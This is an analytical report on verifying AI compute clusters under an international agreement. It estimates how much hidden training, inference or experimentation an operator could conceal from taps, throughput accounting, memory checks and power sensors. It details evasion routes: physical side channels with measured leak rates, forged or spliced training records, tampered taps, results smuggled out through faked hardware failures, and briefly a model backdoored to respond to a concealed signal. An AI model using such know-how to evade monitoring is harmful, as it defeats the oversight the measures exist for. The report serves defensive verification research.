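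| GPU counters | Almost free to read, but trustworthy readings need new hardware features | Each GPU's activity, without content | Reported power that disagrees with an outside meter |
| Bandwidth limit | A few person-weeks in software, or perhaps a year for a secure version | The amount of traffic | Repeated attempts to exceed the limit |
| Network taps | About 0.5–0.7% of the site's cost, and months to several years | Hashes of traffic, with samples examined in a sealed facility | Data that the declared computation doesn't reproduce |

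The cheaper methods can be as intrusive as the more expensive ones. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals, so a prover may object to a rival recording its GPUs' electrical current millions of times a second. The verifier could process the recordings inside the sealed facility and release only the alarms.

None of the first four methods can show that an approved model did forbidden work, because its power use and traffic would look like those of any other inference. Power readings are also too imprecise to show whether a training run with a low MFU was inefficient or shared its chips with a hidden job. Taps and re-execution give much stronger evidence on both points, though they take longer to install.

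Cross-checks such as power readings could make re-execution more efficient by showing the verifier which records to check. Suppose a prover falsifies half of a cluster's records during one hour of a 30-day month. If the cluster is equally busy throughout, those records are about 0.07% of the total, and a verifier sampling at random from the whole month would need about 4,300 checks for a 95% chance of finding a falsified one. If a power alarm identified the hour, five checks within it would be enough.

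## How much work a cluster could still hide

According to Cankaya's research note, an operator who wants to run undeclared work on a monitored cluster has to get instructions in, do the computation without leaving a trace that the declared work can't explain, and get the results out. The operator has to succeed at all three steps, but some are much better guarded than others.

### Instructions, computation and results

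Sending hidden instructions into the cluster is the easiest step, because they can look like ordinary prompts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* mentions devices that would reword incoming prompts, but leaves them to later research because they might make the service worse.

But an instruction is useless unless software or a model inside the cluster acts on it. The prover must have loaded that software or model earlier, and the taps would have recorded the loading. The prover could also train a declared model to respond to a concealed signal. Cankaya's system overview lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem.

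A hidden computation needs processor time that throughput accounting can't assign to declared jobs, memory that the verifier hasn't filled, and a pattern of power use that resembles declared work. If it spans several units, its traffic also has to escape sampling. Each check has a margin of error, and a job small enough to fit within all these margins would leave no usable evidence.

Getting results out is harder, at least in principle, because the verifier can recompute the answers and demand an explanation for anything else that leaves.

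### The bandwidth bound

Cankaya's research note estimates how much a link would have to leak for hidden inference to be useful. His example is a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces about 10⁸ tokens a second. He supposes that the operator wants to smuggle out 0.1% of them, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary. A token's number in the model's vocabulary takes up 16 to 32 bits, so the operator needs

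10⁸ × 0.001 × (16 to 32 bits) = 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s.

Smuggling out 0.01% would take 160 to 320 kilobits a second. Cankaya guesses that a link with all the clean-up measures in place would leak about 100 bits a second. If he is right, the link would be 16,000 to 32,000 times too slow to smuggle out 0.1%.

He describes the numbers behind this as "informed guesses at best", and considers testing them on real traffic the most important open question about whether edge taps are enough by themselves. The leak comes from values that the verifier can't recompute, such as a chip's temperature:

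hidden bits per second = free bits per event × events per second.

Suppose each of the 100,000 GPUs reports its temperature once a second, and the verifier can't check the last digit. A digit carries up to 3.3 bits, so the readings could carry 330 kb/s of hidden data, which is enough for the 0.01% case. A single site-wide average each minute would carry almost nothing. The two sides would have to go through all the outgoing traffic, cutting the number of reports and fixing their format. Standards for fixing formats already exist, including one for digital signatures that prescribes a single way of writing any message in JSON, the format that chatbot services use.

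The estimate of 100 bits a second may be too low. It assumes 10,000 requests a second, while Cankaya's system overview assumes about ten times as many for a cluster of this size. At that rate, any leak proportional to the number of requests would be about ten times larger.

The guess also depends on exact re-execution. If the verifier tolerates rounding differences, the gateway paper's estimate of 0.1 bits per token comes to 10 Mb/s here, three to six times what the operator needs. To stay below 100 bits a second, the answers could contain at most one free yes-or-no choice per million tokens. The gateway paper suggests that the active warden could choose each token itself from about 50 scores sent by the model, which would add only microseconds per token. The paper leaves testing this idea to later work.

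### What a slow leak can carry

The bound applies to an operator who sends hidden tokens out in bulk. An operator who sends out only final answers could secretly keep 0.1% of the cluster (100 GPUs) busy, even though the link can't carry their raw output. Those GPUs generate 8.6 billion tokens a day. At 100 bits a second, the link carries 270,000 to 540,000 tokens a day, or roughly 500 to 1,100 answers of 500 tokens each, so each answer could be the conclusion of 8 to 16 million tokens of hidden reasoning.

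The next table shows how long it would take to send results of different sizes. The faster rate comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that recommends tolerating physical leaks of a few kilobits a second.

| Result | At 100 bits a second | At 5 kb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two methods worked better (1 bit) | 0.01 seconds | less than a millisecond |
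| A 500-token answer | 80–160 seconds | 2–3 seconds |
| A 100 kB computer program | 2.2 hours | under 3 minutes |
| A model with 70 billion weights, one byte each | about 180 years | 3.5 years |
| 1 TB of weights | about 2,500 years | about 50 years |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* argues that practically all meaningful computation produces far more output than such a slow channel can carry. This is true of model weights and of services that message millions of people, but not of the short results at the top of the table. The paper identifies hidden computation with very small results as the main remaining risk and relies on other methods, such as throughput accounting, to catch it.

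### Work inside one rack

A rack joined by copper links is probably the worst case for the verifier, because its chips can cooperate without sending anything past an optical tap. The training run in the throughput example needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At an H100's speed and 40% MFU, 576 accelerators could finish it in about ten months, and newer chips are faster.

Cankaya replies that taps at the edge and on storage still provide most of the protection. They do make it hard to remove the finished model. Copying out a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each would take ten years at 5 kb/s, so the operator would have to keep using it inside the rack. The taps are less effective at keeping training data out. If a 576-accelerator rack received prompts at the same rate per GPU as the 256-GPU block, four months of customers' prompts would contain about as many tokens as the whole training run.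 Baker and colleagues also point out that a cluster can generate training data internally.

To rule out hidden training of this model, a memory check would have to account for roughly 99% of the memory in the planned 576-accelerator rack. Training software commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.6 TB for this model, and the rack should have about 150 TB, according to Cankaya's note.

Throughput accounting looks more promising. If it left only 5% of the rack's time unexplained, the run would take nearly 17 years at an H100's speed, or 20 months on chips ten times as fast. The operator couldn't speed this up by combining many racks, because traffic between them would have to pass the taps. This assumes the verifier can account for each rack separately, which nobody has demonstrated.

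### Permitted models and disguised jobs

If an operator gives an approved model forbidden work, the request and the answer both pass re-execution, so the verifier has to recognise from their content that the work was forbidden.

The evidence that software can do this is thin. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, who built an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude. The inspector distinguished training from inference and estimated model sizes from telemetry, but these tasks are much easier than judging what a conversation is for. Anthropic's own system, Clio, looks for coordinated misuse in customers' conversations, but the company deliberately doesn't let it trigger enforcement automatically.

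Sampling is also a poor way to find rare misuse. If one conversation in a million is forbidden, a verifier who checks 3,000 at random has a 0.3% chance of seeing one. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs handling 17 billion requests a day, the figure used earlier, would have 17,000 forbidden conversations daily. To enforce a ban on rare but serious uses, the verifier would therefore have to screen almost every conversation inside the sealed facility. Software that needs little compute could do a first pass, but it would have to catch requests that operators had written to look harmless.

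Disguised jobs raise a different problem, because their records are false. Re-execution catches many but not all of them. An operator might join the records of two training runs and present them as one. Every segment would then reproduce correctly except the one at the join. If the record has 10,000 segments, checking 300 at random has a 3% chance of finding that segment.

Baker and colleagues therefore recommend cheap tests of every segment, on top of the expensive re-execution of a few. They list properties that an honest training record should have:

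- The run starts from random weights and takes its data in a random order, and the verifier can check that the prover chose neither.
- Partway through, the model remembers the examples it saw most recently better than others.
- The weights don't change abruptly between saved copies.
- Changing the data or the code has the effect one would expect.

Random data order is a strong defence because it defeats any forgery that depends on carefully arranged examples. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these tests, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination would rule out forgery.

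### Leaks that bypass the cables

The discussion of the edge so far assumes that information leaves through a tapped cable, but radio waves, sound, power lines and cooling water can carry it too. MIRI reviewed research on these physical side channels. In his overview, Cankaya describes the survey as his own work, so it isn't an independent check on his other estimates. The survey took three weeks and includes a request that readers look for channels it missed.

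| Medium | Fastest rate cited | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Radio from ordinary memory chips | 300 kb/s at close range, 100 kb/s through 15 cm of concrete | Measured, with standard hardware |
| Power cables, using software alone | 1 kb/s | Measured, with standard hardware |
| Power cables, using a hidden modem | Several Mb/s | Household products |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kb/s at 0.7 m, 180 kb/s at 6 m | Measured, with special transmitters |
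| Vibration in steel | 17 Mb/s through 6 cm | Measured, with special transmitters |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s | Estimated |
| Hidden optical fibre | Mb/s | Estimated |
| Magnetic fields through a metal cage | 40 bits a second at 1.5 m | Measured |

Cankaya's research note, last updated a month before the survey, put the fastest radio leaks at about 1 kb/s from three metres away and called the risk negligible given some basic defences. The survey's figure of 300 kb/s applies at closer range but is still a reason to treat those defences as essential. Most of the fast channels need hardware that doesn't belong in an AI server, so an inspector who found it would have good evidence of cheating. Radio from ordinary memory chips is more worrying because the operator doesn't have to install a transmitter.

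#### Drowning out the signal

The defences rely on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which any channel can carry information:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Here *C* is the rate in bits a second, *B* is the width of the available frequency range, *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. The verifier can reduce *S* with metal enclosures and filters, and raise *N* with a jammer. To hold a channel 1 GHz wide to 1 kb/s, it has to make the signal about 1.4 million times (62 dB) weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken signals by 100 dB across most radio frequencies. But AI racks need openings for air, power and fibre, so MIRI expects the verifier to need jamming as well.

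A jammer could also keep the verifier's own sensors from picking up signals. The survey proposes switching the jammer off at unpredictable moments so the sensors can take readings, or giving the sensors a copy of the noise to subtract. Subtraction has already reduced noise by 39 dB in ordinary radios.

Power cables are the hardest to clear of hidden signals, because a filter that lets the current through also passes low-frequency signals. With 10 kHz of bandwidth and a signal as strong as the noise, each cable could carry 10 kb/s, so the 64 cables in a block of eight racks could carry 640 kb/s. MIRI estimates that jamming and listening could reduce the rate to tens of bits a second per cable. At 50 bits a second each, the 64 cables would still carry 3.2 kb/s, which is most of a 5 kb/s allowance.

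#### Allowances that add up

A leak of 5 kb/s per block is too slow for blocks to train a model together, since a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take 68 years. But a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 174 blocks of eight 72-GPU racks. If every block leaked 5 kb/s to the outside world, the total would be 870 kb/s, between a quarter and a half of what Cankaya's 0.1% case requires. The real total should be lower, because the signals would also have to get through the building's outer defences and might interfere with one another. The parties would still have to set a limit for the whole site as well as for each block.

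MIRI estimates that parts, not counting guards and inspections, would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per block, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. Taking racks apart is especially expensive, at about $4 million each, and checking a small sample may turn up nothing. Suppose 14 racks, holding about 1,000 GPUs, had hidden transmitters, out of roughly 1,400 at the site. Destroying ten racks at random would cost $40 million and have only a 10% chance of finding one. The survey leaves open whether inspectors or saboteurs have the advantage here. Cheaper methods, such as X-rays and partial disassembly, would let inspectors cover more racks.

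### Tampering with the taps

The prover might instead disable the tap, but this would be obvious because the tap's hashes would stop arriving. Cankaya argues in his overview that an attacker would also have to make the monitoring equipment produce plausible output that would survive later audits.

A tap that skips selected traffic is more dangerous, because random sampling can only check traffic that the tap has hashed. Cankaya proposes building each tap from several simple devices from separate suppliers, having them all hash the same traffic, and comparing the results. A saboteur would then have to corrupt every device in the same way. MIRI proposes guards, cameras and a plate of tempered glass under each rack that would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

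No one has seriously tried to defeat any of these methods. Cankaya calls his overview's treatment of attackers under-developed and asks security experts for help. Until someone builds a prototype and attacks it, the chance of catching a tampered tap and the *p* in the deterrence formula will remain unknown.

### Inference, training and experiments compared

The methods protect much better against some kinds of hidden work than others. "Hidden experiments" are short runs the operator uses to learn something, such as whether a new training method works. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measured detection rates.

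| Method | Hidden inference | Hidden training | Hidden experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge taps | Strong against bulk output, weak against short answers | Strong against taking the model away | Very weak |
| Storage taps | Strong if the model is undeclared, useless if it is declared | Strong if the run reads data or saves progress | Moderate |
| Sampling of traffic between units | Weak | Strong if the run spans units | Weak |
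| Throughput accounting | Weak, because decode leaves so much capacity idle | Moderate | Weak |
| Filling spare memory | Moderate | Strong if nearly all memory is covered | Moderate |
| Memory wipes | Weak | Strong against long runs | Weak |
| Power and current readings | Very weak | Strong in laboratory tests | Strong in laboratory tests, if they involve training |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Weak | Moderate | Weak |

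Large-scale hidden training faces the most obstacles because it needs a lot of time, memory and communication, produces a large file, and has a recognisable pattern of power use. It probably also needs more people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews useful against large projects, but not against small deployments that need only a few accomplices.

Hidden inference with a declared model is harder to catch because it leaves hardly any trace in memory, power use or timing. The operator's main difficulty is getting the answers out, and the edge taps only stop that if there are a lot of them.

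Hidden experiments may be the most neglected case. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 55 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ FLOP, or under three hours on 256 H100s at 40% MFU. If 1% of a 100,000-GPU cluster's capacity went unexplained, the operator could run about 34 such experiments a day. Reporting each result to three digits would take 10 bits, or 340 bits a day in total. The operator could send these results out by faking hardware failures, which could carry about 1,000 bits a day. Neither bandwidth nor throughput accounting would stop this. A current sensor on each GPU might, if Kimpson's single-GPU results hold in a cluster. It wouldn't help against experiments that only run existing models, for example to compare ways of prompting them.

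### How much hidden work would matter

There is no agreed figure for how much evasion an agreement can tolerate. Baker and colleagues set a threshold of thousands of chips working for months, but suggest that hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. The research note's example of 0.1% of a 100,000-GPU cluster is 100 chips. Cankaya's overview says that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, but it gives no number. It asks readers what scale would matter and whether the answer differs for training, inference and reinforcement learning. The gateway paper leaves the question to future work.

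The choice of limit largely determines whether the methods are good enough. Two thousand H100s working for three months at 40% MFU perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the entire run in the throughput example. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, those chips make up 2% of capacity. Benchmarks that left 5% of the time unexplained could not rule out hidden work on that scale, even under the survey's fairly generous limit. If the limit were 100 chips, the verifier would have to account for 99.9% of capacity, which throughput accounting seems unable to do.

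The right limit also depends on the rule. Cankaya gives examples of rules that states might agree on, such as a requirement to test models before deployment and a ban on helping unapproved users with biological or nuclear weapons. A mass deployment of an untested model needs many chips and a lot of traffic, so a coarse limit could work for the first rule, but help with a weapon might fit in one answer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when it runs on a small scale. They think on-chip security features and network taps might be able to police small-scale use, but that power meters and similar sensors probably can't, because such use would fall within their margin of error.

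Reducing the computing power a declared cluster could hide to far below what is available on unmonitored chips would add cost but prevent little hidden computation. Any realistic agreement will leave some chips unmonitored, in universities, small companies and gaming computers. An operator who needs only 100 GPUs might find it easier to use those than to defeat the taps, memory checks and sensors in a declared cluster.

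But small violations can add up, as Baker and colleagues point out. If ten sites with 100,000 GPUs each hid 0.5% of them, 5,000 chips would be working in secret. The taps would make it hard to combine these chips in a single training run, but each site could still use its own for inference and experiments. A limit for each site would miss this, so the parties would also need a limit for each country.
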